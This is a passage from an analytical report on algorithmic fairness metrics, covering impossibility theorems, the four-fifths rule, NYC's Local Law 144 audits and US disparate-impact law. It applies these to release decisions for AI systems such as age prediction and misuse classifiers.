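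They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, covering 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race. In 29 combinations, at least one way of selecting people kept all three rates nearly equal. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. For long journeys to work in New York, the base rates of racial groups differed slightly more, ranging from 49% to 69%, but solutions existed when the system selected between 5% and 55% of people.

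These results show that fair selections exist, but not that a developer can find them. The search picked people using their true outcomes, which a real model has to predict. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to make such selections from predictions. Their results do mean that a developer should check the base rates and the tolerance before citing the impossibility theorem as a reason for a large gap.

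Accuracy helps for a reason that Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made precise. For scores that are calibrated across the whole population, they add up the miscalibration within groups and the imbalance between them, weighted by how many people are affected and how far the groups overlap. With a yes/no outcome, the total is

mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

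If groups A and B are the same size, group A makes up 71% of the positives and 38% of the negatives, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying this difference by a mean squared error of 0.10 gives a total of 0.033, so halving the error halves the total. On the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. A total near zero does not prove that a model is fair, because a bias against a group in one term can cancel a bias in its favour in another.

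### Predicting a quantity instead of a yes or no

The impossibility does not always extend to regression, where a model predicts a number such as an income or an exam mark. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the lower or upper half, and it predicts 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and group membership is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

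The groups' average outcomes differ widely, at 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect. They are still calibrated, because a prediction of 0.75 is right on average for both groups, and balanced, because two people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

The counterexample depends on a sudden jump in the predictions, with two people whose outcomes are 0.49 and 0.51 getting predictions 0.5 apart. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the equalities cannot all hold when the group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. Many real models probably come close to meeting the second condition, since predictions tend to be less extreme than outcomes. The counterexample therefore gives a developer little reason to expect all the equalities to hold in an ordinary regression task.

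### Ceilings avoid the conflict

The theorems rule out certain equalities between groups. A subgroup ceiling compares each group with a fixed limit instead, so a model can meet it even where equality is impossible. In the original example, both groups satisfy all of these conditions:

- FPR at most 20%
- FNR at most 20%
- PPV at least 80%

Group B's lower false positive rate doesn't count against the model.

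Limits can still be hard to meet, especially a minimum PPV for a group with a low base rate. If only 1% of a group is positive, a model with an FNR of 20% finds 8 of the 10 positives among 1,000 people. To keep its PPV at 80%, it can raise only 2 false alarms among the other 990, a false positive rate of 0.2%. A developer who applies one minimum PPV to every group in effect requires a much lower false positive rate where positives are rare. It may be better to limit the false positive rate directly, at a level that reflects how much a false alarm harms the person flagged.

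Ceilings also allow error rates to differ between groups. A person in group A who is truly negative is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, and if the consequence is detention, people in group A have reason to object even though both rates are within the ceiling. A developer can add a limit on the gap between groups for the error rate that matters most. With a 5-point limit on the gap in false positive rates, the original model would fail and the improved one would pass.

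### What this means for a frontier model

The theorems apply to the parts of a frontier system that predict a yes/no fact about a user or a request. A clear example is the system announced in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, which is a false negative rate if "under 18" is the positive class.

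Suppose the system also flags 5% of adults by mistake, and that both error rates are the same in every country. In a country where 20% of users are minors, 81% of the flagged accounts belong to minors. In a country where 5% of users are minors, the share is only 48%, so most of the people under teenage restrictions there are adults. The predictive values differ even though the error rates are equal, which follows from Chouldechova's equation. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to treat users as under 18 when it was unsure and to let adults prove their age. Defaulting to under 18 produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. Letting adults prove their age makes each false positive less harmful, provided that adults in every group have documents the system accepts.

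Classifiers that look for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, face the same constraint if the share of harmful requests differs between languages or regions. A release test can conceal this if it uses the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts in every language, as developers often do, because the base rates are then equal. If half of the test prompts are harmful, a classifier with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% has a PPV of 94%. In real use, with one harmful request in a thousand, its PPV would be below 2%. Developers can use such test sets to check limits on the FPR and FNR, but calculating the PPV requires real traffic or an estimate of the real base rate.

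The impossibility theorems do not apply to the rate of wrong answers in a language or the word error rate for an accent, because each group has only one error rate and no base rate enters the calculation. It is mathematically possible for a model to answer 2% of questions wrongly in both English and Zulu. The obstacles are data, money and the difficulty of the task, so a developer who cites the theorems to excuse a gap between languages or accents is misusing them.

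Deciding whether to refuse a request is a yes/no classification. The rates of missed refusals and false refusals can both be equal across languages. A conflict arises only if the release criterion also requires refusals to be correct equally often in each language.

The same limits apply to confidence scores, which are easier to overlook. If a model attaches a probability to each answer, a "positive" is a correct answer and the base rate is the model's accuracy. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Zulu. Its confidence can't be calibrated in both languages and also have the same average across languages for correct answers and for wrong ones. Calibration is the more useful property because a Zulu speaker can use a calibrated score to judge how far to trust a particular answer.

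### When the base rates are themselves wrong

All of these calculations take the measured base rates as given, but critics object that the measurements may be biased. The COMPAS data, for example, record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova notes that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates will differ even if both groups offend at the same rate.

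Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that a tool has an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 20% and a PPV of 80% in both. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, whatever their scores. An evaluator who uses arrests to measure reoffending would get the following figures.

| | True rate, both groups | Measured, 90% arrested | Measured, 60% arrested |
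|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| PPV | 80% | 72% | 48% |

The tool treats the groups identically but appears to be biased against the second. If the arrest rates were different, the same kind of error could hide a real bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) found on two criminal justice datasets that even small biases in the recorded outcomes could cast doubt on the conclusions of such an analysis.

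The theorems still hold for whatever outcome the evaluator records, but the objection changes what a developer should do about a gap. If the difference in base rates comes from the labels, the developer needs better labels and may not have to choose which error rate to leave unequal. Ceilings on error rates have the same problem, because they are checked against the same labels. In the example, the tool's true false positive rate is within the 20% limit in both groups, but its measured rate exceeds the limit in both.

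Frontier developers face this problem whenever labelling accuracy differs between groups. Human raters might mark harmless slang in one dialect as abusive, or teenagers in one country might lie about their age more often than those in another. Developers can have people who know the dialect or language relabel a sample from each group. They can also run a sensitivity analysis like the one Fogliato and colleagues propose, assuming various rates of labelling error for each group and checking whether the conclusion changes. If a plausible error rate would turn a pass into a fail, the developer needs better labels before relying on the result.

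## Comparing selection rates with the four-fifths rule

To calculate an error rate, an evaluator must know the correct outcome in each case, but the records of those outcomes may be biased. The four-fifths rule in US employment law doesn't require these records because it only compares how often an employer selects people from each group. Computer scientists often use the rule to test whether a model is fair, although it doesn't measure accuracy or harm.

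### How the rule works

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which explains the Guidelines, breaks the rule into four steps:

1. For each group, divide the number of people the employer selected by the number who applied. This gives the selection rate.
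2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest one. This gives the impact ratio.
4. Check whether any impact ratio is below 0.8. If so, the procedure usually has an adverse impact on that group.

The agencies give this example.

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 0.60 ÷ 0.60 = 1.00 | No |
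| Black | 51% | 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80 | No |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 | Yes |

A ratio of exactly 0.8 passes. If the ratio is lower, the employer must change the procedure or justify it under the Guidelines, but the ratio does not prove discrimination. The justification is usually evidence that the procedure predicts job performance. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not have to produce this evidence.

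The current text of the Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive attracted an unusual mix of applicants. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying.

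### Where the 80% figure came from

*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (2009) traces the figure to a panel of 32 professionals who advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. California included it in its guidelines in October 1972, six years before the federal agencies adopted it.

When the federal agencies consulted on a draft, some employers asked for a test of statistical significance instead of the four-fifths rule, and some civil rights groups objected that the rule would permit unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both arguments in the notice that introduced the Guidelines, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They said that most employers do not hire enough people for most jobs to rely mainly on significance tests. They described the 80% figure as a "rule of thumb" that would direct enforcement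 towards serious discrepancies, and not as a legal definition of discrimination.

A ratio above 0.8 therefore does not guarantee that a selection procedure is lawful. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring algorithms, warned of this and suggested that employers ask software vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance. The Guidelines are now in doubt because the Justice Department concluded in 2026 that they are unconstitutional.

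### The significance tests that courts use

In a disparate impact lawsuit, plaintiffs must first show that a procedure disproportionately excludes a group. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that courts have generally refused to let the four-fifths rule settle this question. Courts usually ask instead whether chance could explain the difference in selection rates.

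One way to test whether chance explains a difference in selection rates is to express the difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the difference chance would typically produce if selection had nothing to do with group membership. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would cast doubt on chance as the explanation. Chance alone produces a difference of two standard deviations or more about 5% of the time. For small numbers, courts can use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from all the ways the selections could have been divided between the groups.

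The four-fifths rule and the significance tests can disagree, as these invented cases show.

| People selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Probability of a difference at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.80 | Pass | 100% |
| 5 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Adverse impact | 65% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | Pass | 0.5% |

If an employer hires five of 10 applicants from one group and four of 10 from another, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.8. Hiring three instead of four from the second group lowers the ratio to 0.6. But if the employer drew eight names at random from the 20 applicants, the split would be at least as uneven as 5 to 3 about two-thirds of the time.

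With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% easily pass the four-fifths rule. The overall selection rate is 49%, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.49 × 0.51 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) = 0.0071

The difference of 0.02 is about 2.8 standard deviations, which chance would produce only about once in 200 times.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness to the four-fifths rule, because they miss large differences when there are few people. If an employer hires 5 of 10 applicants from one group and fewer than 5 of 10 from another, the exact test gives a probability below 5% only if the employer hired nobody from the second group. This supports the agencies' argument for a simpler rule. With enough data, however, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Selection rates of 30% and 20% are 0.5 standard deviations apart with 10 people in each group,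 1.6 with 100 and 5.2 with 1,000, although the impact ratio is always 0.67. Raghavan and Kim report that courts have no fixed formula and consider both the size of a difference and its statistical significance.

### Applying the rule to error rates

Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of requests from one group and 95% from another. The ratio of success rates is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the failure rates are 1% and 5%, so requests from the second group fail five times as often. With 1,000 requests from each group, the difference would be more than five standard deviations.

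The rule misses this because a fivefold difference in failure rates barely changes the ratio of two success rates that are both close to 100%. The table shows the highest failure rate the rule would allow in a second group.

| Failure rate in the best-served group | Highest failure rate allowed in another group | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 201 |
| 1% | 20.8% | 21 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
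| 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

The better the model works for the best-served group, the larger the relative difference in failure rates the four-fifths rule allows. The rule is therefore least useful for the models closest to meeting a demanding release criterion.

The agencies recognised this problem in 1979. In their example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find an adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the nationwide figures are large enough to rule out chance.

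In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and cadets passed a hair test for drugs, as did more than 99% of white ones. A federal appeals court still found enough evidence of disparate impact to require the city to justify the test.

Raghavan and Kim show that the same arithmetic affects hiring. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which indicates adverse impact. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81, which passes. Yet the hiring rates differ by 17 percentage points in the second case, compared with half a point in the first.

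Applying the 0.8 threshold to failure rates would cause the opposite problem. Failure rates of 0.10% and 0.13% have a ratio of 0.77, so a model would fail the criterion over three extra failures in 10,000 requests. Ratios are also unstable when failures are rare, since one more failure can double a group's rate. A release report should therefore give each group's failure rate as well as any ratio, so readers can judge the relative difference and the number of people it affects.

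### What selection rates leave out

Raghavan and Kim's main criticism of the rule as a fairness metric is that it measures selection and not accuracy. A model that selects people at random should pass, even though it is useless. Suppose 100 people apply from each of groups A and B, 50 in each are qualified, and a model selects 40 from each. If all 40 from group A are qualified but only 20 from group B are, the impact ratio is still 1, even though the model has rejected 10 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B.

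Because selection rates do not measure accuracy, Raghavan and Kim see them as a check on biased labels. If an employer's past managers underrated women, a model that copies their judgments may look accurate for both sexes. Comparing selection rates would still show that it chooses fewer women, because the calculation does not use the managers' ratings.

The rule also needs a yes/no decision. Many hiring tools produce scores, and a developer might find a threshold at which two groups pass equally often even though the tool ranks one group much lower. If recruiters then work down the ranking, the lower-ranked group is still at a disadvantage. Raghavan and Kim consider tests of selection rates ill-suited to AI systems that generate text. To apply the rule to a chatbot's medical answers, an evaluator would first have to decide which answers count as successes. That requires judging accuracy,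 so the rule would lose the advantage of not needing labels.

A pass also depends on the people in the test data. The same hiring model might pass when tested on applicants from New York and fail when tested on applicants from Atlanta. A developer could get a pass by adding well-qualified members of the group with the lowest selection rate, which raises that group's rate without changing the model. If the criterion is a significance test, the developer could use fewer test cases so that the difference is harder to detect. Error-rate criteria can be manipulated in similar ways, such as by choosing easy questions for a language in which the model does badly.

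These problems become more serious when developers use the rule as a target. Some developers of hiring tools test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim warn that this can reduce a company's legal risk without addressing the causes of unfairness. Experts who design a selection test can weigh its accuracy against its effect on different groups, but a developer who relies on an automatic search for a model that meets the 0.8 threshold may have little idea of the alternatives the search rejected.

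Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates. In court, these are a reasonable starting point because nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Before release, developers usually have data with known outcomes, so they can test more than selection rates. Raghavan and Kim recommend that audits also report the model's overall accuracy, and its accuracy and calibration for each group. They add that passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal challenges, because such protection would encourage it to manipulate the audit.

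### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish impact ratios for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers using these tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex, race and combinations of the two.

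The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it.

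In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier analysis of 13 reports had found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because those reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of such reports would include at least one low ratio. A developer who applies the rule to many groups should expect some low ratios by chance.

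Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the highest selection rate in any group is 50%. The group's impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the group, its ratio could range from 0.53 (if the tool selected none of them) to 1.2 (if it selected them all). Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that applicants of unknown race or sex had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

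Some audits revealed little about how employers used the tools. For tools that produce scores, the law requires audits to report the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would learn little from that figure. Employers can rely on data pooled from other companies, or on test data if they have too few real applicants. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which would tend to produce similar rates for every group however biased the tool was.

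Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency responsible for the law examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

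### Using the rule at a release gate

The rule is attractive for a release gate mainly because a developer needs only the model's decisions and each person's group to apply it. The developer could use impact ratios to compare how often a model recommends job applicants from different groups, or how often an age-prediction system classifies users in different countries as adults.

A low ratio should trigger an investigation, as it does under the Guidelines, and not automatically block the release. An age-prediction system may classify a smaller share of users as adults in one country because more of the users there are children. The investigator would need to check error rates on accounts whose owners' ages are known.

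Developers should keep investigating despite a high ratio if there are other signs of trouble. The Guidelines' exception for discouraged applicants has a close parallel in AI products. People whose accents a voice assistant often misunderstands may stop using it, so those who remain in that group may be the ones it understands best. Data from current users would then understate the problem, and the developer would need to test people who had given up or never started using it.

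For failures, a better trigger would combine a limit on the difference in failure rates between groups with a significance test. Neither this trigger nor the four-fifths rule limits the harm itself, so the gate also needs a ceiling on each group's error rate.

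## Justifying a gap and searching for a better alternative

Under US employment law, an employer may keep using a test with a low impact ratio if the test identifies people who can do the job and the employer has not refused a suitable alternative with a smaller gap. A release board, the people who decide at a release gate, could judge a model's gaps in a similar way. The federal government now disputes how strict the legal standard should be, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday may decide whether AI vendors must meet it too.

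### The three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to practices that are neutral on their face. Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

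Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of a case that reaches trial:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
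3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would reduce the impact.

The 1991 Act also reversed part of *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. The Court had ruled that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the plaintiff then had to prove that the reason was inadequate. Since 1991 the employer has had to prove its justification.

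Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify the practice responsible for a disparity. An unbalanced workforce is not enough evidence by itself, because many things could have caused the imbalance. The Act makes an exception when the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, in which case a court may treat the whole process as a single practice. A plaintiff challenging a neural network might rely on this exception.

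Good overall results do not excuse a discriminatory component. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to challenge it. An AI hiring system could have the same problem if a later stage compensates for a faulty first filter, because the qualified people the filter rejected would still be excluded.

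### What a validation study must show

Employers usually justify a test with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, recognise three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related validity: scores predict important parts of job performance.
- Content validity: the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity: the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as spatial reasoning for a surveyor.

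Suppose an employer tests 200 applicants, hires them all regardless of their scores, and assesses their work six months later.

| | Good performance | Poor performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Low score | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The correlation between score and performance is

(70 × 60 − 30 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 110 × 90) = 0.30

A correlation of 0 means the score predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The Guidelines generally require a correlation that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, and this one easily qualifies. That alone is a weak standard, since a correlation of 0.02 would meet it with 10,000 workers. The employer also has to show that the test is useful enough to justify its impact. Like an overall error rate, an overall correlation can hide a small group for whom the test predicts nothing.

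In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found a paper mill's study of its employment tests inadequate. Shortly before trial, the mill had hired an expert to validate the tests. The expert compared workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them, but nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used. The study covered only some of the relevant jobs, and most of the workers in it were experienced and white, whereas many applicants were young, inexperienced and Black.

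AI evaluations can have all of these faults. A benchmark score does not validate a model for medical advice in Swahili if the questions were in English, the graders had no clear standard, or the test left out the kinds of questions patients ask. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the old question of whether a tool measures what the job requires still applies to AI screening. Burrows is a former chair of the EEOC, which enforces Title VII.

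### Repairs that the law restricts

The simplest way to close a gap in pass rates is to give each group its own pass mark. In hiring and promotion, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer with a pass mark of 70 may lower it to 65 for everyone, or replace the test, but may not lower it for one race only. The ban covers only employment tests, so it would not stop a developer from setting a separate threshold for Somali prompts in a safety filter.

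Discarding the results is risky too. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to choose which firefighters to promote. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact and threw out the results. Firefighters who had passed sued instead, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

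The Court held that an employer may take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A low ratio was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had strong evidence of neither. But the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to people of every race while they are designing it. It objected to changing the rules after candidates had prepared for the exam and the city knew who had passed.

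A developer of a hiring model is therefore in a stronger position if it compares designs and fixes its criteria before the model scores real applicants. Choosing one model and applying one threshold to everyone does not adjust anyone's score, so the ban on adjusting scores does not obviously cover it. However, *Ricci* does not settle whether a developer may choose a model because it narrows a racial gap.

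For most AI products the legal parallel is loose, because withholding a speech recogniser does not deny anyone a promotion. Developers still have a statistical reason to fix the criteria before testing, because a team that has seen the results can choose a limit that its model meets. If testing uncovers a serious failure that nobody anticipated, the board should still block the release and record that it added the criterion afterwards.

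### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Two models can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group are qualified.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified |
| Selected from B | 30 qualified, 0 unqualified | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified |
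| Errors in A | 20 | 20 |
| Errors in B | 20 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1 |

Model 2 removes the gap in selection rates without making anything worse for group A. It does this by missing fewer qualified people in group B and selecting more unqualified ones.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should look for models like the second one. Unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, there are others that are about as accurate but make different predictions. A company is unlikely to have found the one with the smallest disparity by luck, so with some effort it will almost certainly find a better one. If that is right, a plaintiff at the third step could often point to an alternative.

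Two equally accurate models can still differ in usefulness. In the example, 88% of the people model 1 selects are qualified, compared with 80% for model 2. An employer with few interview slots might have a good reason to prefer model 1, while one struggling to fill vacancies would prefer model 2, which finds 80 qualified people instead of 70. The third step therefore depends on what the developer was trying to achieve, and the developer's account of that goal is more credible if it was written down before the search.

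One way to search is to train the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as its starting values and the order of the training data. The developer then compares the versions. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Suppose 5% of retrained models would have a much smaller gap. The chance that 60 retrainings would miss all of them is

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

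After 60 failures, the developer can be fairly confident that such models make up less than about 5% of those it could get by retraining. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) presents a more refined stopping rule, which puts an upper limit on how much the gap is likely to shrink with further retraining. A developer could show this limit to a court, but it covers only retraining of the same kind, and better data might reduce the gap further.

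Searching also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement is independently off by about 2 points. The smallest measured gap would average about 1.3 points. For this reason, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) defines an alternative by its expected performance on new cases rather than its measured results on one dataset. A developer can guard against this problem by testing the chosen model on data not used in the search.

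The same paper proves that finding a classifier with a lower disparity at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. An ordinary search may still find a better model, because the result is about the worst case. But the result undermines any demand that a developer prove it has found the least discriminatory model possible. It would be fairer to require a documented search of reasonable size.

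Retraining a frontier model from scratch 60 times would be far too expensive, but developers produce many cheaper variants, such as versions saved at different points in training or tuned on different mixes of data. If a team already compares these variants on coding and mathematics, also comparing their error rates by language or accent costs little beyond the tests themselves.

### The dispute over the law

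On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that employers who are liable for unequal results will be tempted to manage those results by race, since nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and it cites New Haven as an example. It also objects to the burden of validation, since the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

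The office does not reject disparate-impact claims altogether. It would keep them as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it proposes a stricter reading of each step:

- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
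- The plaintiff must prove that the alternative would be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

The National Women's Law Center (2026) disagrees in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, arguing that only Congress and the courts can change the law and that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. It adds that a statistical disparity alone has never made an employer liable, because the employer can always justify the practice.

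The Supreme Court has given some support to the worry about incentives. It warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based solely on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. But parts of the office's remedy fit the statute poorly. A practice can be convenient without being a "business necessity", although the office cites older cases that read "necessary" as merely useful. The statute also doesn't require an alternative to be "equally effective". The office takes that phrase from *Wards Cove* and an earlier opinion that only four justices joined, but the statute refers to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

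The opinion also creates a problem for developers who search for alternatives. An employer's refusal to use an equally effective alternative can be taken as evidence that it meant to discriminate. Yet the office also considers it intentional discrimination to adopt a neutral practice in order to change the racial balance. A developer might reduce both risks by recording a nonracial reason for adopting an alternative, such as finding more of the qualified applicants.

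Federal enforcement had largely stopped before the opinion. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* (Allen and Timko) reports that the EEOC stopped investigating claims based only on disparate impact in September 2025. Private plaintiffs can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

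The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In the latest reported step, the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). OPM, the federal personnel agency, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires federal hiring tests to be job-related. Rescission would remove the standard method of proving that a test is justified, but employers would still have to prove it.

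Some states are moving the other way. Allen and Timko list California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois as states that have recently written liability for unintended discrimination into their own rules. California and New Jersey have also adopted the Uniform Guidelines, so the guidelines could stay in force there after the federal version ends. In New Jersey, a plaintiff can win even if the proposed alternative is less effective than the employer's practice. The Illinois law specifically covers employers' use of AI. A company that sells one hiring model nationwide has reason to design it to meet the strictest of these states' rules.

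### Whether the AI vendor is liable

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Title VII covers any "agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by letting its software screen applicants (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

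In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead on this theory. She reasoned that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out older workers.

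In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The action covers a period in which Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications. Workday argues that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive notes. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so it is of little help to Workday here. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

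Chang, who favours holding vendors liable, would decide whether a vendor is an employer's agent by looking at who makes the hiring decision. A vendor whose software rejects applicants would be an agent, and so would one whose recommendations recruiters almost never override. A company that publishes model weights for employers to run themselves would not be, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

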